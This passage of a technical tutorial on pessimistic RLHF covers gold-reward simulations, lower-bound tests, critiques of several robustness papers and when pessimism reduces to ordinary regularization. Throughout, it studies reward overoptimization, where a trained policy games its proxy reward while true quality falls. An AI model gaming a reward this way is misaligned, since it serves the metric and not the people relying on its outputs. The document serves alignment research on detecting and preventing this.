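A single checkpoint is the better choice if its worst case is close to the mixture's. In the example, the worst case for always answering A is only 0.02 lower than the mixture's. But with ten equally well-supported responses, mixing raised the worst case from 0.41 to 0.71, which could justify serving several models or distilling them into one.

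## Measuring true quality with a held-out gold reward

The checks so far test the policy against reward functions that fit the recorded preferences. A policy can pass these checks and still be poor, because every reward function in the class may share the same error. A developer therefore also needs a measure of quality that played no part in training. Asking people to judge every checkpoint costs too much, so most researchers run a simulation in which a gold reward model replaces the annotators.

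### Building the simulation

The set-up comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small model imitating a strong gold model as an analogy for a large proxy imitating human preferences.

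For an adversarial run, the developer should:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for comparisons, one for policy training and one for evaluation.
2. Generate pairs of responses to the comparison prompts and label them with the gold model.
3. Train the proxy on these labels, then run the game with the same comparisons in the preference loss.
4. At each checkpoint, sample responses to the evaluation prompts from the policy and the baseline, and score them with the gold, proxy and adversarial rewards.
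5. Keep the gold scores out of every training decision, including the choice of radius, learning rate and checkpoint.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. But the guarantees of pessimism assume that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal{R}$, and a proxy-sized network may be unable to represent a much larger gold model. It therefore helps to also run a simulation with a gold model of the same architecture and size as the proxy. $\mathcal{R}$ then contains the true reward by construction, so this simulation tests the training separately from the assumption, which the simulation with the larger gold model tests.

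Gao and colleagues marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying the gold reward by any number above 1 makes such labels more likely, so the best fit has infinitely large reward differences. For a test of pessimism, it is better to draw each label at random with probability $\sigma(r_{\text{gold}}(x,y) - r_{\text{gold}}(x,y'))$, because only sampled labels give the gold reward a meaningful likelihood. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling and found the results noisier.

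### Evaluators that did not label the data

Some experiments use an unrelated reward model as the evaluator. Its disagreements with the proxy then reflect both errors in the proxy and differences between the preferences on which the two models were trained. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) found in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an off-the-shelf proxy agreed with their separately trained gold model on 73.6% of response pairs. Training the proxy on comparisons labelled by the gold model raised agreement to 85.7%. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from different training labels, which pessimism about the proxy's own data could not be expected to fix.

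A judge model, such as GPT-4 comparing two answers, has the advantage of working on runs trained with real human labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimization relied on synthetic settings, and adds a run on a public preference dataset with GPT-4o in place of human judges. A judge's verdicts give win rates between policies, but its preferences didn't generate the training labels, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the adversarial value lies below its ratings.

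The gold-reward simulation and the two kinds of evaluator can't replace each other. The simulation tests a training recipe rather than the production run, which uses human labels and has no gold reward. The developer therefore has to repeat the recipe on gold-labelled comparisons, ideally with the same prompts, and assume that the result carries over to the production run.

### Plotting the whole curve

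The basic plot shows the gold, proxy and adversarial values, each relative to the same baseline, against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Each seed should have its own thin line. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead pools seeds by sorting their checkpoints into KL ranges and plotting the mean and standard deviation of the gold reward in each. This makes a cleaner figure, but if some seeds never reach the highest range, the mean there describes only the seeds that did.

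A single peak value loses much of this information. The gold reward isn't available in a real run, so nobody can tell when quality has peaked and training should stop. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) describe a case where ranking policies by their peaks gives the opposite order to ranking them at the end of training. They trained small language models to judge stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, and then used the small judges to train policies that write fiction. One such policy reached a gold Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge never reached 803 but was at 542 at the same step. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point fall means the earlier checkpoint would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

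The same experiments show why checking the proxy's accuracy cannot replace measuring the gold curve. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold labels on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered directly. But policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold reward in seven of eight matched settings.

How far should the plot extend? Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning roughly follows

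$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the reward returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The policy therefore loses its whole gain at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the KL divergence of the peak. A run that ends shortly after the peak shows very little of this fall. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also shows that the harm from optimizing a proxy instead of the gold reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so two methods that look alike near the reference model may separate later.

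Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, and a policy can also change in ways that increase KL without affecting any reward. The developer should also plot gold value against proxy value, because the two methods looked much more alike on that plot in their results.

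### The adversarial value as a lower bound

Ordinary RLHF makes no promise about where its curves lie relative to each other, but pessimism does. Let $L$ be the policy's value relative to the baseline under the adversarial reward, and $G$ the same quantity under the gold reward. If the gold reward is in the plausible set and the adversary has found the worst reward in that set, then

$$L \le G.$$

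The adversarial curve should therefore run below the gold curve at every checkpoint where the adversary is at its best response. In the penalized game, the adversary also pays for a poor fit, and the condition becomes

$$L \le G + \lambda\,\big[\ell(r_{\text{adv}}) - \ell(r_{\text{gold}})\big].$$

In the example with A, B and C, let the gold reward be the true reward from the cycling run, 0.8 for A and −0.2 for C. The gold reward's likelihood drop is 0.77, well within the limit of 2.

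| Run | Adversarial value | Gold value |
|---|---|---|
| Solved game: 94% A, 6% C | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Weak adversary: always C | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Adversary with $\lambda = 0.01$: 20% A, 1% C, 79% B | 0 | 0.16 |

The solved game passes. The weak adversary, with an allowed drop of only 0.02, fails badly because its estimate is a large improvement over the baseline, but the policy is worse than the baseline. In the last row the bound holds, but it implies only that the policy is no worse than the baseline.

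#### Putting both values on one scale

The adversarial and gold rewards can be compared only if they use the same unit, meaning that a given difference in reward corresponds to the same chance of winning under either one. If the labels were sampled from the raw gold scores, the units already match. Otherwise, the developer can fit the proxy to the gold model's probabilities. Gao and colleagues did this by scaling the gold scores to unit variance, then multiplying each proxy's scores by the constant that made them best predict the probabilities implied by the scaled gold scores.

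In an adversarial run, the adversarial reward must get the same multiplier as the proxy. An adversary can make its estimate pessimistic by shrinking the rewards, and fitting a separate multiplier would undo that. Both values must also be measured relative to the game's own baseline. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average reward to zero, which is right here only if the initial policy is the baseline.

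The inequality holds for average reward differences but can fail for average win rates. If every response beats the baseline by 0.5 under the adversarial reward, the average difference is 0.5 and the win rate is 62%. If half the responses win by 6 under the gold reward and half lose by 4, the average difference is 1.0 but the win rate is only 51%. The test should therefore use win probabilities to set the reward scale, then compare the averages of the rescaled differences.

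Added label noise distorts the scale. If an experimenter flips 30% of labels, a response that should win 90% of the time wins 66% of the time, and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.66, a factor of 3.3. A response that should win 60% of the time wins 54% of the time, and its log-odds fall by a factor of 2.5. No single multiplier corrects both, so the lower-bound test works best without added label noise.

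#### Reading a violation

If $L$ exceeds $G$ by more than sampling noise, which the developer can judge by bootstrapping the difference over prompts, the next step is to compute the gold reward's likelihood drop. If that drop is within the limit and the reward network can represent the gold reward, then the adversary could have chosen the gold reward and done better than it did. The size of the violation, $L - G$, is then a lower bound on how much the adversary could still gain, and computing it requires no search. For the policy that always answers C, the violation is 1.07, so an adversary with an allowed drop of 2 could gain at least 1.07.

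If the gold reward's drop is over the limit, either the plausible set is too small or a chance pattern in the labels has misled the proxy. With sampled labels, no reward function predicts new comparisons better on average than the gold reward, so a threshold based on held-out fit should include it. A threshold that excludes it is too strict or is based on too few comparisons. If the drop is within the limit but fresh adversaries can't remove the violation, the reward network probably can't represent whatever makes the gold reward score the policy so low.

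Violations on individual prompts are normal because the adversary lowers an average. In the solved game, C has an adversarial reward of 0.44 and a gold reward of −0.2, but the policy produces C too rarely for this to matter.

In the solved game, the adversarial value is 0.44 and the true gain is 0.74, so the bound captures about 60% of the gain. If the gold value rises steadily while the adversarial value stays far below zero, the bound is too loose to give any assurance about the policy, and the adversary may be vacuous. The training might still work, because the policy depends on how the adversarial value ranks policies, not on its level, but the developer could not tell from the adversarial value whether it had worked.

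### AdvPO's synthetic experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO with 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies on one dialogue dataset and one summarization dataset. They sampled labels from the gold scores, then mislabelled 30% of pairs at random. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the worst overoptimization, and trained for 1,500 steps.

With ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising on both datasets while the gold reward began to fall. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed small. The run had no KL penalty, so something else in the method must have limited the divergence. The adversary is an obvious candidate, but AdvPO also pulls the policy towards the chosen responses in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues plot the gold and proxy rewards but not the adversarial value, so their curves don't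 show whether the worst case was a valid lower bound.

The AdvPO paper also checks whether the method's uncertainty estimate identifies the proxy's errors. In responses saved every 10 steps of PPO training, the estimated uncertainty rose with the difference between gold and proxy rewards. Uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this difference less well, and on summarization they didn't rise consistently.

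This is encouraging evidence that AdvPO penalizes the right responses, but pooling responses from a whole run could produce a correlation even if the uncertainty estimate didn't distinguish good responses from bad ones at any given step, because uncertainty and the proxy's errors both grow over time in an overoptimized run. A stricter test would compare responses of similar length to the same prompt, all from the same checkpoint.

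In a separate experiment with human preference data, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and asked three people to vote when its judgments conflicted or it called a tie. AdvPO beat PPO by 31% to 20% on 200 dialogue prompts, with the rest tied, and by 75% to 18% on 100 summarization prompts. The dialogue result is only just beyond what chance would explain, while the summarization result is well beyond it. Because these runs used a KL penalty, they are better evidence that AdvPO works in practice than for any one explanation of why it works.

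### When worst-case training did worse than none

Wang and colleagues, however, found that standard worst-case robustness performed worse than no robustness. Their own method minimizes worst-case regret, which is the largest gap, across all plausible rewards, between the chosen policy and the best policy for that reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with each method, using five seeds, and recorded the highest gold reward relative to the initial policy.

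| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, soft version with growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, no robustness | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO, no robustness | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, hard version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Standard worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The standard method's policy had moved about as far from the initial model as the winner's, so its low score was not due to staying too close to that model. Wang and colleagues attribute the score to excessive pessimism. That may well be right for their adversary, which has the same budget however many comparisons support a response. The adversary in the reward–policy game can change the reward more where data are scarce, so the 0.79 is weaker evidence against that kind of pessimism.

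In the same table, three further methods for reducing overoptimization scored between 0.87 and 0.96, so, surprisingly, all five established remedies that Wang and colleagues compared did worse than plain PPO. One likely reason is that peak gold reward scores each method at its best point in training, so it misses the benefit of a remedy that mainly prevents the later fall. The full curves, which Wang and colleagues also publish, are the better basis for judging the methods.

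They also report the difference between gold and proxy reward at each peak, and treat the winner's −1.10 as better than PPO's −1.15. But they centred the two rewards separately and left each on its own scale, so the size of this difference has no clear meaning.

#### What the evaluator was used for

Wang and colleagues never used the gold model to reward policy updates, but they did use it in three other ways. It labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to train the proxy, which is normal in this set-up. They also used the measured discrepancy between gold and proxy on a pilot set to set the base ambiguity budget, which limits how far the adversary can move the rewards. Finally, they tuned the remaining hyperparameters on validation prompts scored by the gold model. Their appendix describes only one held-out set, of 512 prompts, which they also used for the published curves.

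The comparison is less convincing for two reasons. First, the robust methods used information that would be unavailable in practice, because a developer with real human labels has no gold model to measure how wrong the proxy is. Second, Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of five budget coefficients and four temperatures for the winning version, while the appendix describes no comparable search for the standard worst-case method. A budget that suits the regret method may be too large for the worst-case method.

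Choosing the best of 20 settings also inflates the winning score. If all 20 were equally good and each measured peak had a random error with standard deviation $s$, the best would appear about $1.87s$ too high. A standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole 0.16 lead over GRPO. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the inflation due to seeds, but not the inflation due to the prompts or the gold model's biases. To address those as well, every method should be tuned equally on one set of prompts with one gold model, then evaluated on different prompts with a different gold model.

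The regret method probably helps somewhat when the proxy is imperfect. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods' curves moved closer together, as they should if robustness protects against proxy errors. The policy's small size is a lesser concern, because Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But Wang and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens and trained only a small adapter, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for larger runs.

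### Whether learned and true performance move together

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) use a simpler criterion in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*. They plot a policy's performance under the learned reward and under the true reward during training, and call a method insufficiently pessimistic if the two trends disagree. Their tasks involve simulated robots that hop, walk or run, so the true reward is known exactly and they don't need a gold model.

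Their method restricts the policy to actions close to those in the recorded data. In the examples they show, the policy's performance under the learned reward and its true performance rose and fell together. Without regularization, and also with a KL penalty, the two moved in opposite directions in several cases. On seven of nine datasets, the best policy found during training with their method had a higher true score than the best one found with the KL penalty.

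Trend agreement is easy to compute and needs no common scale, because it depends only on the direction of change. A developer can make it less subjective by taking pairs of checkpoints from the same run and counting how often the same checkpoint scores higher on both rewards. A separate count for checkpoints after the gold peak is useful, since nearly any proxy agrees with the gold reward early in training.

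For an adversarial run, however, the comparison should use each checkpoint's worst-case value, estimated with fresh adversaries of equal strength, instead of its proxy value. When the policy in the example moves from always answering C to the 94/6 mixture, its gold value rises from −0.20 to 0.74 and its worst-case value rises from −1.0 to 0.44. Its proxy value falls from 1.10 to 0.87 because pessimism worked. Gold and worst-case values can also agree by falling together, so the test should check the gold curve's level as well as its direction.

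### Errors that the gold model shares

A gold model is itself a trained network, so it can have the same flaws as the proxies. In all three of the main language-model experiments above, the gold model and the proxies came from the same family: LLaMA for AdvPO, DeBERTa for the regret method and Qwen for the story judges. If the gold model and a proxy both overvalue long or confident answers, a policy that exploits this weakness scores higher on both, and the plot shows no overoptimization. The 95.2% agreement in the regret study is a warning sign because Wang and colleagues had not trained that proxy on the gold model's labels. The two models may therefore also share many mistakes.

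Raychev and colleagues report that their gold judge matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but note that this does not establish how well it judges stories written by an optimized policy. The gold judge answers without reasoning first, as did the small judges that came out ahead, so a shared bias could have contributed to their lead. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

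A second gold model from another family, trained on other data, would catch some shared errors. Human comparisons of a few checkpoints, chosen before anyone looks at the gold curve, would catch more. If people prefer an early checkpoint but the gold model scores a later one higher, the developer should rely on the human judgment.

Even a perfect gold reward measures only how good the policy is. In the regret study, plain GRPO, stopped at its peak, beat all but one of the robust methods. The robot experiments achieved matching trends by restricting actions, without an adversary. A high, stable gold curve is therefore consistent with a solved pessimistic game, but also with a policy that some other constraint kept close to its data.

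## When pessimism and regularization are the same penalty

An adversary and another constraint that could have kept a policy good are sometimes the same thing. A worst case over reward functions often works out to the proxy value minus a penalty, and a developer could have added the same penalty to the loss without thinking of an adversary. Two such runs have the same objective, so no measurement of their policies can tell them apart.

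### A fixed budget for changing rewards

The clearest case comes from the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which training on the worst-case value did worse than plain PPO. Their adversary may change the rewards of the responses to a prompt by a total of at most $\delta$. If the policy gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the adversary changes that response's reward by $\Delta_i$, the policy's value is

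$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i + \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i, \qquad \sum_i |\Delta_i| \le \delta.$$

Lowering response $i$ by one unit costs the policy $\pi_i$, so the adversary does best by spending the whole budget on the policy's most likely response. The worst case is therefore

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

This is a penalty on concentration. It spreads probability over more responses, and it takes no account of where the data lie.

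In the example, the proxy rewards are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and 1.10 for C. Always answering C is worth $1.10 - \delta$, splitting evenly between C and A is worth $0.975 - \delta/2$, and splitting evenly among all three is worth $0.65 - \delta/3$. The best policy always answers C until $\delta$ reaches 0.25, then splits evenly between C and A until $\delta$ reaches 1.95, then splits evenly among all three. It never gives A a higher probability than C, although A has 25 times as many comparisons.

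Wang and colleagues' own method minimizes the worst-case regret instead. To make the policy regret not choosing response $i$, the adversary raises that response's reward by $\delta$. The policy collects a share $\pi_i$ of the increase, so the worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

A response threatens the policy if it has a high proxy reward and a low probability. The solution assigns probability to the strongest threats until $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ is equal for all of them.

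| Budget $\delta$ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% C | 100% C |
| 0.5 | 50% C, 50% A | 75% C, 25% A |
| 1 | 50% C, 50% A | 62% C, 38% A |
| 3 | a third each | 48% C, 40% A, 12% B |

The regret version keeps more probability on the response with the highest proxy reward than the worst-case-value version does. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret version does at least as well as the worst-case-value version whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. That assumption excludes the errors that pessimism is meant to guard against. If the true rewards are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for C, the even split has an expected reward of 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the regret policy at $\delta = 1$ and 0.74 for the 94/6 mixture from the likelihood-based game.

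Other budgets give other familiar penalties. If the adversary could change each reward separately by up to $\delta$, it would lower them all by $\delta$, which doesn't change the best policy. Subtracting a baseline makes the same adversary penalize the policy's distance from that baseline, as it did earlier for responses that nobody compared.

The data do affect the penalty in a variant that Wang and colleagues analyse but don't use in their algorithm. This variant limits the weighted total $\sum_i \mu_i|\Delta_i|$ to $\varepsilon$, where $\mu_i$ is response $i$'s share of the compared texts. Changing a rare response's reward now adds little to the total, and the penalty becomes $\varepsilon \max_i \pi_i/\mu_i$. A makes up 48% of the compared texts and C 2%. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best policy answers A 96% of the time and C 4%, close to the solution of the original game.

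### One effective reward

Hahami and colleagues give another example of an adversary that disappears into an ordinary objective. They start from a probability distribution $p$ over the reward of each response, which could come from several separately trained reward models. The adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but it pays for the KL divergence between them with weight $\rho$. Its best choice is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\rho}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards, and the result is a single number:

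$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big[\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\,\big] = -\rho \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\rho}\big].$$

Training can use this effective reward in place of the proxy with no other changes. $\tilde r$ runs from the ensemble's minimum at small $\rho$ to its mean at large $\rho$. In between, the first two terms of its series expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by $2\rho$. Earlier work on ensembles used this variance penalty as a heuristic, and it is exact if $p$ is a normal distribution.

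Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is then 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| Weight $\rho$ | Effective reward | Mean minus variance$/2\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −13.0 |

The last row matters because Hahami and colleagues set $\rho$ equal to $\beta$, the weight of the policy's KL penalty, and 0.05 is a common value for $\beta$. They say the two weights play different roles and that they tie them only for simplicity. They also recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the higher terms. But at $\rho = 0.05$ that formula gives a reward far below the lowest reward from any ensemble member, a failure they point out for small weights. A developer who uses the formula should choose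 $\rho$ separately from $\beta$.

With a KL penalty on the policy, pessimism of this kind is also equivalent to changing the reference model. Let $u(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the mean reward $m(y)$. For each response, the objective is then

$$m(y) - u(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = m(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-u(y)/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training on the mean reward, with a reference model that gives uncertain responses less probability. At $\beta = 0.05$, reducing a response's reward by 0.2 has the same effect as making that response about 55 times less likely under the reference model.

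The translation also works in the other direction, because an ordinary KL penalty is itself the result of a game against an adversary:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_g \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - g] + \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big] \Big\}.$$

Here the adversary lowers each response's reward by $g(y)$ and incurs a penalty set by the reference model. Its best choice is $g(y) = \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the rewards of responses that the policy has made more common. The identity is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which Wang and colleagues use to argue that their adversary's budget should grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Every run with a KL penalty therefore has an adversary in this formal sense, but the adversary's penalty has no connection to the recorded comparisons.

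### Staying near the data as crude pessimism

Buckman and colleagues argue that staying near the policy that produced the data is a special case of pessimism, and a poor one. They work with sequences of decisions, but the argument is simpler for a single response. Let $u(y)$ be the uncertainty about response $y$, let $U$ be an upper bound on it, and let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of responses in the data. The policy's average uncertainty is

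$$\sum_y \pi(y)u(y) = \sum_y \pi_D(y)u(y) + \sum_y \big[\pi(y)-\pi_D(y)\big]u(y) \le \text{constant} + U\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_D),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A penalty on the distance from the data is therefore what remains of an uncertainty penalty when every response is treated as maximally uncertain.

The example shows how much information this loses. At the radius of 2, the uncertainty is 0.44 for A and 2.31 for C, a ratio of more than five. With a trivial bound of 3, the distance penalty is 1.56 for always answering A and 2.94 for always answering C, a ratio of less than two. Moving probability from B to A raises the reward by 0.85 per unit but raises the penalty by 3, so the best policy matches the data distribution and answers B half the time.

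More data doesn't help the cruder method, the distance penalty. With 100 times as many comparisons and the same win rates, the likelihood-based game switches to always answering C, because the evidence now supports it, while the distance penalty and the policy it produces stay the same. Buckman and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated grid world as they increased the dataset from one recorded step to 200,000. The uncertainty-based method approached the best possible policy, but the method that stayed near the data did not.

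A developer could weaken the distance penalty as the dataset grows, but Buckman and colleagues argue that a principled schedule would need an uncertainty estimate, which the developer might as well use directly. They also concede that in 2020 the trivial bound was the only uncertainty function anyone could compute for a neural network. Ensembles and AdvPO's last-layer formula are attempts to improve on that bound, and how much they improve on it depends on how well their estimates reflect the data.

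### A small divergence that still goes wrong

*Sail into the Headwind* contains a proposition against treating closeness to the initial model as a safe, if crude, form of pessimism. One of its constructions has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The initial model gives X and Y 42% each and Z 16%. This is already the best policy in the class, because the construction limits how far apart the probabilities can be. Nearly all of the $N$ comparisons are between X and Y, and each has only a $1/N$ chance of being between X and Z.

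With probability at least 37%, exactly one comparison involves Z. The annotator prefers Z in that comparison 27% of the time, so the misleading dataset occurs at least 10% of the time. DPO's loss on that comparison keeps falling as Z becomes more likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training therefore raises Z's probability as far as the policy class allows, even if it gets X and Y exactly right. The final policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the true value drops from 0.84 to 0.67. Its KL divergence from the initial model is only about 0.10.

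So a small final divergence is no evidence that a policy was trained pessimistically. The proposition is a weaker argument against KL penalties in general. If the developer had trained a separate reward model with bounded scores and used a heavy KL penalty, the policy would have stayed near the initial model, which is the best one here. The failure occurs in methods like DPO, where the implicit reward can grow without limit on a single comparison.

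The paper's own method, POWER, replaces the KL divergence in the penalized game with a weighted entropy and, like RPO, ends up with an imitation loss. It recovers the best policy in this construction if the adversary is strong enough. For 100 comparisons, a weight $\eta$ above about 0.05 suffices. Raising Z takes probability from X and Y, which make up nearly all the chosen responses, and this increases the imitation loss too much to be worthwhile. POWER loses more than 0.2 in a mirror-image construction, where one unlucky comparison counts against a good response that the initial model already favoured, because pessimism about the data doesn't help when the initial model is more accurate than the data.

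### Why the kind of distance matters

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a different case against the KL penalty. They argue that it measures the wrong distance. Define

$$\kappa(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which equals one plus twice their chi-squared divergence. Suppose the reference model wrote the compared responses, and let $\epsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on reward differences between such responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the proxy's average error on the policy's responses, measured against the reference model's:

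$$\text{error under } \pi \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)}.$$

The KL divergence has no such property. If the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 times and the policy gives it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.6, which most developers would consider small, but $\kappa$ is about 101. If the proxy overrates that response by 10 and is right about everything else, its error is about 0.14 on the data and 1.0 under the policy.

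The inequality also shows why a chi-squared penalty counts as pessimism. Since $\epsilon\sqrt\kappa \le \beta\kappa + \epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, the proxy value minus $\beta\kappa(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the policy's true value, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$ for the bound to tighten with more data.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference model gives a safe response half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and a worthless fourth response has the remaining probability. The two possible reward functions both give the safe response a reward of 1/2, but they disagree about which rare response is worth 1 and which is worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the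 data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and the developer may end up with the wrong one.

At $\beta = 0.05$, a KL-penalized policy trained on the wrong reward function gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the log-ratio in DPO's loss. With the same reward function and $\beta$, its policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and the safe one 99%. The policies differ because a KL penalty lets a reward advantage of $R$ multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while χPO's chi-squared penalty limits the factor to roughly $1 + R/\beta$.

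A larger $\beta$ would prevent the KL policy's failure here, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others and a heavy penalty keeps the policy from exploiting that advantage. With both prompts, no choice of $\beta$ makes the KL policy's loss shrink faster than $1/\ln n$, whereas χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

RPO's loss fails in the same construction. The solution to the original max–min game is the safe response, which is worth 1/2 under both reward functions. But RPO relies on exchanging the maximum and minimum, which isn't valid here because a set of two functions isn't convex. As a result, the loss can't distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

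*Sail into the Headwind* proves that χPO also fails on X, Y and Z for $\beta$ up to 1/3, which seems to contradict the other paper. It explains in a footnote that Huang and colleagues assume the reference model wrote the compared responses. Under that assumption, distance from the reference model measures how poorly the data cover the policy. In the construction with X, Y and Z, the reference model produces Z 16% of the time but Z almost never appears in the comparisons, so the distance doesn't measure coverage.

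Experiments in *Sail into the Headwind* loosely fit this explanation. On a chat benchmark, χPO did clearly worse than DPO in both settings that used an existing preference dataset, and about as well or slightly better in both settings where the initial model wrote the responses. The starting models also differed between these settings, so the data source may not fully explain the results.

### Which comparisons were collected

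The chi-squared penalty is pessimistic in one run and not in another, even though its formula is the same in both. A useful distinction between pessimism and incidental regularization therefore has to be based on how the penalty relates to the data. Pessimism depends on which comparisons the annotators made, while incidental regularization would act the same way if they had made different comparisons.

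We can apply this to the example by keeping the proxy rewards fixed and changing the evidence behind them. Suppose A had beaten B in 7 of 10 comparisons and C had beaten B in 75 of 100. The proxy rewards are still 0.85 and 1.10, but C is now the well-supported response. The table compares the policies under the two datasets. In the last two rows, the reference model gives all three responses equally often, and B gets the remaining probability.

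| Objective | Original comparisons | Changed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible set of radius 2 | 95% A, 5% C | 5% A, 95% C |
| Budget weighted by coverage, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 96% A, 4% C | 9% A, 91% C |
| Unweighted budget, worst-case value, $\delta = 1$ | 50% A, 50% C | 50% A, 50% C |
| Unweighted budget, worst-case regret, $\delta = 1$ | 38% A, 62% C | 38% A, 62% C |
| Effective reward, $\rho = 1$, with KL weight 0.5 | 61% A, 28% C | 26% A, 66% C |
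| KL weight 0.5 alone | 35% A, 58% C | 35% A, 58% C |

The effective reward passes because the variance of the table's distribution is the inverse of the information in the comparisons. An ensemble whose members disagree equally about everything would fail. An adversary that acts mainly on responses nobody compared would also fail, because its penalty depends on the assumed bound on rewards.

Early stopping at a fixed step is incidental by this standard, because the same proxy would produce the same policy at that step. A penalty on distance from the data is an intermediate case, because it depends on which texts annotators saw but doesn't weaken as evidence about those texts accumulates.

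An imitation loss needs a stricter version of the test, because changing the comparisons usually changes the chosen responses that the policy imitates. That would change the result of plain supervised training too, without any adversary. The stricter test keeps the chosen responses and changes only the rejected ones. For example, if each chosen response had been paired with a near-copy of itself, the comparisons would contain almost no information about rewards and the plausible set would be much larger, but the imitation loss would be exactly the same.

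## Experiments that separate pessimism from incidental regularization

An adversarial run usually differs from an ordinary one in more than the adversary. It may also have a KL penalty, an imitation loss, a set of reference responses, smaller rewards or its own rule for choosing a checkpoint. Any of these could prevent overoptimization, and none of them depends on which comparisons annotators made. A developer can conclude that the adversary prevented it only after doing runs that vary the adversary and each of these other features separately.

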